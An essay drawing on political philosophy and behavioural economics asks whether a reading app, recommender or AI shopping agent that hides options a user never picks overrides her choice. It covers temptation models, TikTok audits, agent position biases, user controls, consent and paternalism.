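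Pettit thinks even Berlin required too little for freedom. Suppose every door is open, but only because a doorkeeper happens to like you, and he could close any of them tomorrow with impunity. If open doors were enough for freedom, you could free yourself from a hostile doorkeeper by flattering him until he let you through. Pettit finds this as absurd as the idea that a prisoner could free himself by learning to love his cell. His example is Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, who may be able to do much as she likes, but only while her husband indulges her.

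Berlin requires two probabilities to be low, and Pettit requires four. For Pettit, the chance of interference with the article and with the clip must each be low while the doorkeeper is friendly, and must stay low if he turns hostile. In a later paper, *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011), Pettit calls Hobbes's requirement non-frustration, Berlin's non-interference and his own *non-domination*, which means that nobody has the power to block the person's options.

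On Pettit's view, the user was already unfree while the app still showed her the clip, if it could have removed anything from her screen at any time and she had no means of stopping it. Removing the clip only exercised a power the app already had. Pettit was writing about citizens, wives and states, and a reading app has far less power over someone who can delete it than a husband had over his wife in 1879. But his view still explains why someone might object even to an app that always predicts her picks correctly.

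### If she would have chosen the smaller menu

The outcome test has a problem closer to home, in the very model that gave the app a reason to remove the clip. In their 2001 paper, Gul and Pesendorfer give the person preferences over pairs, each consisting of a menu and a pick from it. The clip tempts her away from the article if she prefers

(article alone, article) to (article and clip, article)

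She picks the article in both pairs, but she cares which pair she gets. So the app's defender can't easily claim both that removing the clip benefits her and that she ends up with what she would have had anyway. If removing the clip benefits her, it is because she ends up with a different pair. If only the article matters, she ends up with what she would have had anyway and gains nothing.

He could answer that menus matter to her welfare but that her choices concern only what she picks from them. This position is coherent, but it is strange in a theory whose first example is a woman choosing a restaurant. When she chooses the restaurant in the morning, she is already choosing the menu she will pick her lunch from at noon.

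If a person's choice includes her menu, an app could also override her by showing the clip rather than hiding it. A self-control type would choose the menu without the clip, so an app that keeps showing it to her every evening denies her what she would have chosen.

The argument is sound if she has asked for the clip to be removed. A casino overrides a gambler's choice when it readmits him after he had himself banned, even though this gives him more options. If he then gambles, he still hasn't withdrawn his request. Gul and Pesendorfer make this point in their 2002 paper with the example of a man who commits himself never to smoke, is unexpectedly offered a pack of cigarettes, and starts smoking. He smokes because the cigarettes are there, but he would still prefer that they weren't.

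The argument that hiding options respects a user's choice is much weaker when she would have asked for them to be hidden but never did. If an official fills in a voter's ballot the way she was about to, she gets the vote she would have cast, so the official passes the outcome test, but she hasn't voted. An app that correctly guesses which menu a user would choose likewise makes the choice for her. An app that keeps showing both options leaves that choice to her, provided it has a setting for changing the menu that she can find and use. Without such a setting, an app denies her the choice whichever menu it shows.

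An earlier request may not always deserve priority, either. Rasmusen (2012), in *Internalities and Paternalism*, discusses a "precommitment criterion" that judges what is good for a person by what her earliest self would have committed her to. It seems sensible for someone deciding a year ahead whether to take up smoking. Rasmusen then applies it to a man who commits himself to climb Mount Everest without oxygen next year so that he can boast about it at a party tonight. Few would say that, once on the mountain, he must defer to what he wanted at the party. The reverse argument therefore works only if the user would stand by her earlier request. This is easier to suppose of a self-control type, since on Tuesday evening too she would rather read without a struggle.

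### Where she has expressed no preference about menus

Gul and Pesendorfer hold that a person's welfare is whatever her choices reveal it to be. On their view, a claim that a policy would benefit her is wrong if she would refuse the policy. They consider it a merit of their theory that it can be refuted in this way.

An app with only a log can't estimate her utilities, so it has nothing to test. It also can't treat her silence as agreement. If she has never used a setting that removes clips, her behaviour, read strictly, suggests that she prefers to keep them, though she may instead not know about the setting, not care, or be tempted in the way Noor describes. None of these explanations means that she chose the smaller menu. On Gul and Pesendorfer's own principle, removing clips when she has expressed no menu preference rests on a guess about her welfare that she has not yet had a chance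 to refute.

Bernheim and Rangel's *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009) offers a principle for judging what is better for a person whose choices conflict. It defines a choice situation as a menu together with the conditions of choosing, such as the time of day or how the options are presented. One option is strictly better for her than another if she would never pick the second when the first is available, in any situation that counts. If her picks vary with the conditions, neither option is better. Analysts may exclude situations in which she misunderstands what she is choosing. In an example Rasmusen quotes from the pair's earlier work, American visitors to London look left and step out in front of traffic coming from the right, which nobody takes as evidence that they wanted to be hit.

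By this criterion, the article is better for the app's user than the clip, because she would never pick the clip when she could have the article. But the app has to choose between a menu with the clip and one without it, and ranking the two options doesn't settle which menu is better for her. A diner who would never order fish when steak is available ranks steak above fish, but that doesn't mean she is better off if the restaurant stops serving fish.

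To compare the menus, we have to treat them as the things she chooses between. If she has never faced that choice and nobody knows how she would make it, the criterion can't rank them. If we do know, the result depends on what kind of user she is. For the self-control type, using the same numbers as before, the menu with only the article is worth 10 on Sunday and the menu with both options is worth 5, so she would choose the smaller one. On Tuesday evening, with the clip already in front of her, she is indifferent between the menus because she will read the article either way, with the same effort. This tie means the smaller menu is not strictly better, but Bernheim and Rangel also define a weaker ranking that allows for ties. The smaller menu is better for her under that ranking because she sometimes chooses only the smaller menu and never only the larger one.

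The user who would give in would also ask on Sunday for the clip to be removed, but on Tuesday she would insist on keeping it. Her choices conflict, so the criterion ranks neither menu above the other. An analyst could resolve the conflict by excluding her Tuesday choice, but she is not like the visitors in London, because she knows what is on the screen. The criterion therefore supports removal more readily for the user whose picks would stay the same than for the one whose picks would change, which is unusual among arguments about restricting people for their own good. That support depends entirely on the user's choices between menus, and an app with only a log of picks has no record of those.

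### When resisting is worth something to her

All this assumes, as Gul and Pesendorfer do, that a temptation can only make a person worse off. But some people may enjoy resisting one. Someone who has given up drinking may keep a bottle in the cupboard and take satisfaction in every day it stays shut. If the app's user takes the pride in resisting that Ek and Samahita describe, she used to read an article and turn down a clip every evening, as Sen's fasting woman turned down food, and now she only reads the article. In that case, the outcome test fails even on its own terms, because turning down the clip was part of the outcome.

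One reply is that this describes a different user. Someone who values resisting more than she minds the effort would rank the menu of both options above the article alone, so she would not be a self-control type. Her ranking would violate Set Betweenness, and an investigator could detect this by asking her to rank the menus. The people in Toussaert's experiment who ranked the menu of both options first and never read the story may have wanted the freedom to change their minds, but some may have wanted the satisfaction of resisting.

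The objection can hold even for a user who finds the temptation a strain. If her pride in resisting were worth 2 to her, the menu with both the article and the clip would be worth 5 + 2 = 7, still less than the 10 she gets from the article alone. Removing the clip would take away something she values but leave her better off on balance. A person can also value self-control without wanting more occasions to use it.

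These replies refute the claim that removing an option must harm anyone who takes pride in resisting it. They don't justify an app hiding an option without asking the user, because a drinker who is proud of leaving a bottle unopened and one who wishes it were out of the house have the same record of not drinking it.

### Three senses of "override"

The word "override" has covered at least three different things in this dispute. Someone may *change her pick*, so that she ends up with an option she would not have taken from the original menu. Someone may *shrink her menu*, so that she can no longer take an option that was open to her. Or someone may *displace her say over the menu*, by settling which options she has when that was for her to settle. The three come apart in both directions:

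| What the app does | Changes her pick | Shrinks her menu | Displaces her say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes an article she would have read, unasked | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Removes a clip she never picks, unasked | No | Yes | Yes |
| Removes that clip because she asked | No | Yes | No |
| Keeps the clip after she asked for it to go | No | No | Yes |
| Shows the clip but would block it if she reached for it | No | Yes | Yes |

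The three-step argument is valid for the first sense, where the outcome test is true by definition, and it proves only that the app hasn't changed her pick. Berlin's view and the counting rule apply to the second sense. Merely hiding the clip doesn't strictly shrink her menu, but on Berlin's view it can still make her less free.

Shrinking a menu can't be wrong in itself, or the app would wrong her by doing it at her request. The complaints against removing options unasked and against ignoring her request must both rest on the third sense. If she has never decided anything about clips, then strictly speaking the app pre-empted a decision rather than overriding one.

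That complaint holds only if the user had the right to decide what was on the menu. A newspaper editor who drops a column gives every reader fewer options but overrides no reader's decision, because readers never had a say over what the paper prints. A company that assembles a feed might claim the same editorial right. The claim is less convincing when the company still offers the clip to everyone else and withholds it from one user because of what it has inferred about her self-control.

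## How recommenders and AI assistants leave options out

Any feed or shortlist has to leave out nearly everything. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) reports that Amazon's Shop Direct service includes more than 100 million products from over 400,000 outside merchants. No assistant could show a customer more than a handful of them, and it would be odd to complain that it had hidden the rest. Before we can say an app has hidden the clip, we need to know what to compare the user's screen with.

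### What counts as hidden

We could compare an app's recommendations with everything the user could find by searching, but this shows only whether the app has removed a clip. By this standard, an app with a good search box hides nothing. Search results are also a ranked list, often from the same company, so the same question arises about what they leave out.

To see what a recommender leaves out, we could compare a user's feed with the unpersonalised list a newcomer would see. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) recorded such lists for *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, an audit of TikTok using automated accounts. An account that skipped every video, standing in for a newcomer, got 17 cooking videos out of 200. One that searched for cooking and then watched every cooking video it came across got 89. By this comparison, the second account lost 72 videos on other subjects, although the feed was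 only following what it watched. For rare interests, the comparison can instead understate what is hidden. The newcomer's list had only three sports-betting videos, so if an app stopped showing them to someone who used to see dozens, it would seem to have hidden hardly anything. A newcomer's list also doesn't stay unpersonalised for long, because TikTok's algorithm uses even skipped videos as information.

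The user herself would probably compare her feed with what she saw last month. That comparison works for the reading app, which showed the clip for sixty evenings and then stopped. But a new user has no earlier feed, and feeds also change because new material appears or people's habits change. If a user took up gardening in March, everything that gardening posts displaced from her April feed would count as hidden.

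These comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about the same feed. In one experiment, Kaplan and colleagues gave several accounts the same history of watching cooking videos. Accounts that kept watching them got a feed that was 30.5% cooking. Accounts that marked each one "Not Interested" got 4.75%, which was not significantly different from an unpersonalised feed. Those accounts had lost most of the cooking they used to see, but their feed was missing little compared with a newcomer's.

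The experiment also suggests a better comparison, with what the same system would have shown the same user if it had not drawn a particular inference about her. Copying an account and changing one thing about its behaviour comes close to this. A user study, *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), used a browser extension to drop a small random share of the videos TikTok had just recommended to participants, so the researchers knew which videos each person would otherwise have seen. By this standard, the reading app hides the clip if it would have kept showing it had it not inferred that the user never picks it. The company can check this by running its system with and without the inference, but the user can't, because she sees only one version of her feed.

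### A recommender that allows for temptation

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, designed a recommender around two utilities much like those in Gul and Pesendorfer's model. Each item has some "enrichment", which plays the part of commitment utility u, and some "temptation", which plays the part of v. The user picks the item with the highest choice score:

λu + (1 − λ)v

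where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much enrichment counts for her when she picks. If λ is one half, the scores rank options exactly as u + v does.

The user can also do something else, such as open another app, study or sleep, which Anwar and colleagues call her outside option. This can explain why someone never picks an item she would value. One of the three researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched after four months, and later saw it on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do.

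The recommender's goal is to maximise the total enrichment from everything the user consumes, on or off the platform. Anwar and colleagues prove that a simple rule achieves this if the system knows everything except which outside option is available at the time. The rule is to recommend, in each round, the item that gives the highest expected enrichment when the user's only alternative is her outside option. They call it "locally greedy" because it doesn't take later rounds into account. It works because the user always takes the highest-scoring item, so recommending a list is equivalent to recommending only its top-scoring item, and because putting the greedy item first never reduces total enrichment.

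Suppose a documentary has u = 9 and the user would pick it 20% of the time, while a popular science show has u = 6 and she would pick it 70% of the time. If she would otherwise scroll through something worth 1, the documentary yields 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 on average and the show yields 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.5, so the system recommends the show. If she would otherwise study for an exam, worth 8, the documentary yields 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 8 = 8.2 and the show yields 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 8 = 6.6, so the system recommends the documentary, mainly because she will probably ignore it and study.

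To apply the rule, a company has to estimate u and v separately, which it can't do from picks alone. *Recommended Selves* (2026) similarly argues that behavioural signals correlate poorly with people's second-order desires, their desires about what to want. Someone may watch a kind of video often and still think it a waste of time. To separate u from v, Anwar and colleagues add ratings. They assume that a rating also mixes u and v but gives more weight to u than a pick does, because people reflect more when they rate something than when they choose it.

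In the reading app example, suppose that u and v count equally when the user picks, and that u gets three-quarters of the weight when she rates. The clip, with u = 4 and v = 6, then has a choice score of 5 and a rating score of 4.5. If the app had both scores and both sets of weights, it could solve two equations for u and v. In practice, it records only which item scored highest, so it has to estimate the scores and the weights together from many picks and ratings.

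In this model, people rate only what they have consumed, so a user who never picks the clip has never rated it. The app has to estimate the clip's u and v for her from other people's ratings and picks, combined with what she thought of other items. If it concludes that the clip tempts her, it does so because the clip tempts people who otherwise resemble her. This may be a reasonable guess, but the app can't confirm it from her own record.

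### Simulated users and simulated clicks

Anwar and colleagues tested their recommender on 1,000 simulated users choosing among 250 items. After 25 rounds of random recommendations, each system chose 15 items to show in each of 50 more rounds. The other systems recommended items by enrichment alone, by temptation alone, by ratings or by predicted clicks. The new system gave users more enrichment than any of them, even when it had to estimate u and v from past data.

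When the platform's items were better for users than the outside options but less tempting, recommending by clicks or by temptation alone did better than recommending by ratings or by enrichment. Recommendations based on ratings or enrichment didn't hold users' attention, so users left for outside options that were worse for them. A system that hides everything tempting can therefore do harm, even if its only goal is enrichment.

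Anwar and colleagues tested their system on MovieLens, a collection of 32 million real film ratings from about 201,000 people. The data don't record which films people were offered, so the researchers simulated the offers from the dates of the ratings, treating films outside their sample as outside options. They also assumed that temptation does not affect ratings on the site. Their system again did better than recommending by ratings or by clicks. But the temptation values came from the simulated offers, and the viewers in the test were simulated to pick films according to the model, so the test provides no real evidence that anyone was tempted.

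### What the clip is worth to such a system

The reading app's user picks the article whether or not the clip is on the screen, so her enrichment is 10 either way. Hiding the clip therefore gains nothing toward the goal that Anwar and colleagues set. A system built to help people with temptation would have no reason to hide the clip, even though it is the one thing this user finds hard to resist.

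They do discuss something like a temptation cost when they explain their design philosophy. Tempting but unenriching recommendations, they write, create desires that are "costly to fulfill yet unsatisfying to leave unmet". But their formula counts only the cost of fulfilling the desires. As an illustration, we can subtract Gul and Pesendorfer's temptation cost from the enrichment of the item she picks:

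| What tempts her | What she picks | Enrichment alone | Enrichment minus temptation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app shows the article and the clip | Article | 10 | 10 − (6 − 1) = 5 |
| The app shows only the article | Article | 10 | 10 − (1 − 1) = 10 |
| The app shows only the article, but she has a game with v = 5 on her phone | Article | 10 | 10 − (5 − 1) = 6 |

With the extra term, hiding the clip gains her 5, as it did in Gul and Pesendorfer's model. But if the game is available all along, hiding the clip gains her only 1, as it did when the quiz stayed on the menu. Unlike the quiz, the game is an outside option, so the app can't hide it. A reading app on a phone may therefore help her much less than the single-menu model suggests, unless opening something else is enough trouble that it doesn't tempt her.

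The extra term also changes the value of a long list. In the original model, items she would pass over are harmless, so the app can add any number of them. With the temptation term, an added item can make the list worse for her if it is the most tempting thing on the screen. Experiments have the same drawback, because if the app brings back the clip for one evening to see whether she still ignores it, she has to resist it again. Anwar and colleagues notice a similar trade-off. The system learns more about a user from a varied list, but such a list is also more likely to include something that draws her away from a better item.

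### A user who never resists

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, start with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips while hoping the host will take it away. They model such a person as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and responds only to the item in front of it. System 2 thinks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the person's real ones.

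In their basic model, a user goes through a feed one item at a time. With probability p, an item appeals to system 1, and she moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether she stays. At first, system 2 gets an average value of V from each item, but after each one there is a chance of 1 − q that it has had enough and gets no more value from the session. Each item also takes up time worth W elsewhere. If she uses the platform at all, her expected welfare from a session is

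(V − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part is what she gains while her system 2 preferences still favor staying, and the second is what she loses afterwards, while system 1 keeps her scrolling. The expected number of items is 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

With V = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, a feed that never appeals to system 1 gives her 5 items and a welfare of 10. She consumes 6 items with a welfare of 9 if p is 0.5, and 14 items with a welfare of 1 if p is 0.9. Above about p = 0.91, a session would leave her worse off than staying away, so she stops using the platform. If the company measured only session length, the feed would appear to improve as p rose, until she quit.

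Resisting an item can't make the user worse off in this model, because she never resists one. If an item appeals to system 1, she goes on to the next one, and if it doesn't, system 1 does nothing, so system 2 never holds system 1 back. Her welfare depends on the value of the items she consumes and the time they take, so an item she was shown and passed over doesn't affect it. The model therefore can't represent a guest who successfully resists looking at a bowl of chips all evening.

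Kleinberg and colleagues also consider a screen that offers several items at once. The user scans them in random order and takes the first that appeals to system 1. If none does, she uses system 2 to choose the best one or leave. If each of ten items has a 10% chance of appealing to system 1, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With five items, it is about 41%. A shorter list can therefore help her, though it also leaves fewer good items to choose from with system 2. Kleinberg and colleagues construct a case in which the longer list is better for the user even though she consumes less. But hiding an item that never appeals to system 1 would not change the chance that system 1 makes the choice.

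Under both models, therefore, hiding an option is justified only when it changes what the user consumes. That is also when the app is most open to the charge of overriding her choice. To justify hiding an option she always resists, a designer would have to add the disutility of resisting temptation to the model and find a way to measure it.

### When a recommender should hold back

A recommender can also withhold a suggestion when it's unclear whether the suggestion would help. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, propose this for systems that suggest places to go. A restaurant across town may suit a person's tastes and still not be worth the drive. They define net utility as the benefit of the activity minus the cost of travel, plus a random element. They also offer two tests that a suggestion might have to pass.

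The first test requires a high enough probability that net utility will be at least zero. Suppose a restaurant would give someone 10 units of utility, the trip takes away 7, and net utility is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5. The probability that she will be glad she went is then about 73%. A system that required 80% would suggest somewhere closer or make no suggestion. The second test limits expected regret, which is the gap in net utility between the suggestion and the best alternative. If a nearby café would have given her a net utility of 6, then, ignoring the uncertainty, her regret from choosing the restaurant would be 3.

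Uğurel and Yabe describe that alternative as the best one she would have chosen on her own, but their formula uses the best one available anywhere. The two are the same only if she would have found the best one without help. If she would have overlooked the café, she is better off with the restaurant than the formula implies.

In this framework, following a suggestion burdens people and turning it down doesn't, so the framework also gives no reason to hide something a user always ignores. If a travel app suggests nothing, every restaurant in town is still open and visible from the street, but if a reading app leaves a clip out of a feed, the user may have no other way to find it. The same system may therefore have to choose between leaving an item out to avoid a bad recommendation and showing it so that the user can find it.

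### Shortlists and agents that buy

Shopping assistants leave out far more than a feed does. Guo and colleagues distinguish two ways they work. With "assistance", the system recommends a few products and the customer chooses, as with Amazon's Rufus or ChatGPT's shopping research. With "delegation", the system selects the product and the customer only approves the purchase. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, which can fill a cart and make routine purchases, is a step toward delegation, and Meta's Muse can research products and buy them with the customer's approval.

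Their paper presents a theoretical model of a market with three products, in which a perfectly accurate shortlist can leave a customer worse off. In the model, people who compare two products give too much weight to price or quality, whichever stands out. The prices in this example are invented. Without an assistant, a shopper compares a blender that is worth $100 to her and costs $61 with one that is worth $40 and costs $31. The difference in quality stands out, so she buys the better blender and gains $39 in value. An assistant then replaces the worse blender with a third one, which is worth $80 to her and costs $42, and the price of the best one falls to $60. Now the difference in price stands out. If she gives quality only four-fifths of its proper weight, she buys the $80 blender. She gains $38, a dollar less than before, although the best blender was on her list and had become cheaper.

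As with the decoy laptop, removing a product she would never have bought changed what she bought, but this time the product that replaced it caused the change. The same problem arises in feeds, because an app that hides the clip has to fill the space, and whatever it shows there will affect how she sees the article.

When a user delegates the choice and sees only the result, there is no comparison to distort and nothing to resist. If the reading app's user asked an agent to choose one thing to show her each evening, it could give her the article, and she would have the full 10 instead of 5. Even an agent that only imitated her past picks would work for her, because she has always picked the article, but it would show the clip every evening to a user who gives in to it.

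The user can still accept or refuse the article, but she can't pick another from the agent's list because she never sees the list. She no longer resists the agent's ranking because she no longer chooses among the options. The other options all disappear from her view at once, so her behavior provides no further evidence about any of them. If she asked for this arrangement, it is a kind of user-initiated hiding, although she may not have consented to each omission.

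AI agents also leave options out for reasons unrelated to the user. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) sent Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since superseded, to a mock shop that displayed eight products. The researchers told the models to buy something that would suit a typical person. Claude chose one fitness watch, the Fitbit Inspire, 45% of the time, while the other two chose it about 25% of the time. The models never chose some brands of stapler, including Amazon Basics and Arrow.

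A product's position on the page strongly affected whether the models chose it. All three favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude the two middle columns, and Gemini the third and fourth. The published estimates imply that moving a product from the bottom row to the top multiplied its odds of being chosen over an otherwise identical product by about 3.4 for Claude, 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini. Telling the agents to ignore position did not significantly reduce the effect. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top.

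Some agents also missed plainly better options. When one product had a slightly higher rating than seven otherwise identical ones, GPT-4o, an older model, failed to choose it 71.7% of the time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose it. Newer models may do better on such tests, but a new version can also bring a new bias, as the Gemini update did.

If someone shops through such an agent, her record of never buying an Arrow stapler reflects the agent's habits rather than her tastes. A shop that stopped showing her Arrow staplers for that reason would be treating the agent's bias as her preference. A designer who wants to learn from a record of picks would first have to know whether the shopper or the agent made them.

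### What user controls do

Users have some control over what a feed leaves out. Kaplan and colleagues report that TikTok users can refresh the feed, filter out videos by keyword, and mark a video "Not Interested". The "Not Interested" option is easy to miss because it appears only when a user opens the "Share" menu or presses and holds a video. According to *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), YouTube lets people clear their watch history, and TikTok lets them switch off some personalisation.

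In the TikTok audit, Kaplan and colleagues tested whether such a control works. They ran fifteen experiments, five each on cooking, fitness and sports betting. In each, copies of an account with an established interest in the topic went through 200 more videos. Some copies skipped every video, while others watched the videos on the topic and then marked them "Not Interested". Both reduced the topic's share of the feed. In ten experiments, "Not Interested" reduced it significantly more than skipping did, even though those accounts had watched the videos first.

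Of the accounts here, those that skipped most resemble a user who never picks the clip. In the separate cooking test, skipping cut the share of cooking videos from 30.5% to 16%. So TikTok's feed already responds when people skip things, without their asking. It showed the topic less often but didn't hide it, at least within 200 videos.

Kaplan and colleagues then had some accounts start watching the topic again. Among accounts that had skipped it, those that resumed watching got significantly more of the topic than those that went on skipping in all five cooking experiments, four of the five on fitness and two of the five on betting. The topic came back less often for accounts that had used "Not Interested", but it did for some.

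Whether this is a fault depends on why the user started watching again. If she has changed her mind, the feed should show her those videos again. But if she asked on Sunday to see no more betting videos and gave in to one on Tuesday, the feed cancels her request because of one lapse. The experiments couldn't measure how often either happens, because they used automated accounts, which have no wishes. But they show that "Not Interested" is a weak form of commitment, since a user can undo it by watching what she wanted to avoid.

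Screen time limits can be stricter. *Recommended Selves* cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which people could set phone limits that they could not easily override. The economists concluded that there was "clear evidence that people have self-control problems". Such a limit holds even if the user later wants it lifted, but it restricts how long she spends in an app, not what kinds of things she sees there.

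Wu and colleagues tested more detailed controls with 19 people, using a mock-up of TikTok. Sliders let users decide how much their searches, stated interests or past behaviour should count, and a "data diary" showed how actions such as skipping a video had changed what the feed recommended. Participants said that these features helped them understand and influence their recommendations. Since the mock-up did not run a real feed, the study can't show whether people would use the controls every day or benefit from them. Still, a similar diary would let the reading app's user find out that ignoring the clip made it disappear, which she can't do now.

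When an AI agent shops for a customer, she can refuse a purchase, which protects her against a bad choice. But if the agent picks one stapler out of eight and she approves it, she still doesn't know what the other seven were, or that the agent might have picked a different one if the page had been laid out differently.

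## Consent and who starts the hiding

A user who approves the one product an agent picked hasn't necessarily agreed to lose the other products. In the reading app, too, how much the user has agreed to depends on who first suggested hiding the clip and what the app asked her.

### Four ways to lose the clip

Suppose a user changes the app's settings to hide clips that start by themselves. This request expresses a preference about which options she sees. It leaves some details open, such as whether a silent clip counts, but it doesn't need to include her reasons. A user who expects to resist the clips and one who expects to give in would make the same request, and both would get what they want.

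She might instead state a goal, such as reading more in the evenings, and let the assistant choose what to hide. Her goal implies that the article alone is better for her than the clip alone, but it is weak evidence that she wants the clip hidden, because a user who isn't tempted by the clip would say the same. This user also already reads every evening, so hiding the clip wouldn't help her read more. It would help only if she meant that she wanted to read without a struggle, and the assistant would have to guess that.

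The assistant might instead point out that she has passed over the clip for sixty evenings and offer to leave it out. If she agrees, she expresses the same menu preference as she would by asking. But the assistant chose the moment and the wording. If it asks on Tuesday evening, the question may draw her attention to the clip, and she may tap "yes" only to dismiss the question.

If the assistant hides the clip silently, she has expressed no menu preference at all.

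| How the clip goes | What she has said about her menus | What is left to guess |
|---|---|---|
| She names it | She prefers the menu without clips | What counts as a clip, and for how long |
| She states a goal and the assistant selects | Nothing directly, only that reading is better for her than watching | Which options to hide, and whether she wants any hidden |
| The assistant proposes and she approves | She prefers the menu without the clip | Whether she understood the question and meant the answer |
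| The assistant hides it silently | Nothing | Whether the clip tempts her, whether she will want it later, and whether she minds not being asked |

People seem to want a say when an assistant decides for them. Xu, Tamò-Larrieux and Rossi (2025), in *Acceptability of AI Assistants for Privacy*, held focus groups with 11 experts and 26 potential users about an imaginary assistant that would handle privacy decisions such as cookie notices. Participants generally agreed that it should rely mainly on preferences users had set in advance, but disagreed about whether it should also learn from behaviour. The potential users wanted regular reports and the power to override the assistant, and did not want it to decide anything without their approval. Xu and colleagues recruited these users through a Dutch law faculty. The users had no working product to try, so they might behave differently with a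 real one.

These wishes are hard to satisfy together. Participants liked the idea of an assistant because it would save time, but an assistant that asks for approval every time saves little. Approving each clip before it is hidden also exposes the user to temptation, because she has to look at it. She could instead approve a rule once, on Sunday, and let the app apply it. The menu preference would still be hers, although the app would have to interpret it.

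### Whether she would have agreed

A company that silently hides the clip may argue that the user would have agreed if asked. The best-known standard of this kind comes from *Nudge* (2008), in which Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein recommend presenting options in ways that make people "better off, as judged by themselves".

Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, argues that Thaler and Sunstein use the phrase "as judged by themselves" in two senses. In the first, a person's judgement is whatever she would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. In the second, it is a judgement she actually holds, even while she fails to act on it. As an example of the second, Thaler took away a bowl of cashews at a dinner party because his guests were eating them too fast, and they immediately thanked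 him.

The first sense gives little support to hiding the clip. A user with complete self-control would presumably read the article easily and have no reason to want the clip gone. Only the real user, who finds it hard to resist, has that reason. The second sense suits her better, because she would be glad to lose the clip on both Sunday and Tuesday. But she has to hold that judgement herself, and the app has to find out whether she does, whereas Thaler's guests could see what he had done and tell him what they thought.

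Sugden objects to the first sense because it lets planners substitute their judgement for other people's. He imagines a man called Bill who eats a high-fat diet for years and believes he is eating sensibly. An expert may know better, but she can't claim that Bill wanted someone to steer him away from fat.

Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, replies that most cases are easier than this. Many people have a clear preference in advance, like Edna, who means to join her university's pension plan, never gets round to it, and is glad when the university enrols her automatically. Others admit to a problem with self-control, as did 70% of the roughly 200 people Sunstein surveyed online. He finds it harder to apply the standard to someone like Mary, who is equally content with whichever health plan is the default, cheap or expensive. He concedes that the planner can't use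 her own judgement to choose between them, and has to investigate directly which would be better for her.

Sugden (2017), in a rejoinder with the same main title, *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, objects that the survey set the bar very low. It covered any issue of self-control, large or small, and opened with "Many people believe", which is itself a nudge towards saying yes. Sugden would rather count people who take up ways of restricting themselves. One British betting firm offered a "panic button" that let gamblers lock themselves out of their accounts for a fixed period. They locked about 3,000 accounts a week, equal to roughly 0.1% of the firm's 2.7 million online users. This figure leaves out anyone who underestimates the temptation, whereas Sunstein's 70% includes people whose only difficulty is with saving money. Neither figure would help the reading app decide about one user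 and one clip.

Sunstein also cares whether people approve of the result afterwards. In one example, Gretchen's employer moves the salads to the front of the cafeteria, and she starts eating salad and likes it. If she disliked it, he says, the nudge would fail the standard. Silent hiding is unlikely to fail this way, because the user doesn't know what is missing. The app's user enjoys her article as before, and she would enjoy it just as much if the app had hidden something she was saving for a tired evening. Edna, by contrast, knows that she is in the pension plan and can leave it.

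### Whether silent hiding is paternalistic

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin writes that one person treats another paternalistically if he interferes with her liberty or autonomy, without her consent, and only because he believes it will promote her good. Silent hiding clearly meets the condition that consent is absent, which Dworkin applies even to people who don't know about the interference.

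The condition about interference is harder to apply. Dworkin describes a wife who hides her own sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal, and he leaves open whether this limits the husband's liberty. A company could similarly say that it may hide its clips because it owns them. *Internal and External Paternalism* adopts a wider condition, which requires only interference with a person's decision-making. Hiding the clip would meet this condition even if the user could still find it by searching, because the app has changed what she considers when deciding how to spend the evening.

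Whether silent hiding meets the condition about motive depends on why the company does it. If the company hides the clip to make room for an advertisement, the hiding isn't paternalistic, although the user loses just as much. If its staff hide the clip only because they believe she will be better off, the hiding is paternalistic even when they are right. Raising her welfare from 5 to 10 doesn't change this, because she still hasn't consented.

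Dworkin's entry also describes paternalism as interfering with someone against their will, when they would prefer not to be treated that way. A self-control type wants the clip gone and might object only that nobody asked her. Whether the description fits her case depends on whether the treatment is having the clip hidden or having it hidden without being asked.

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin proposed a different account in 2000. In her view, people act paternalistically when they substitute their own judgement or agency for another person's, on a matter that is legitimately hers to control, because they regard their own as superior. This need not restrict her liberty or aim at her welfare. Silent hiding meets this definition if the user has a rightful say over what the app shows her and the company thinks it can manage that better than she can. The company needn't disagree with her. If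 its staff believe she would want the clip gone but would never get round to saying so, they are still acting in her place because they think they are better at it. But if the app drops unpopular items only to save space, neither Shiffrin's definition nor Dworkin's three conditions apply.

Calling an act paternalistic doesn't settle whether it is wrong. In the earlier essay *Paternalism*, Dworkin divides John Stuart Mill's case against paternalism into an argument from consequences and an argument from the value of free choice. The first creates only a presumption against interfering, and even the second allows some interference. For example, Mill would not let people sell themselves into slavery, because that would end their freedom to choose. An evening clip doesn't threaten that freedom for someone who always reads the article.

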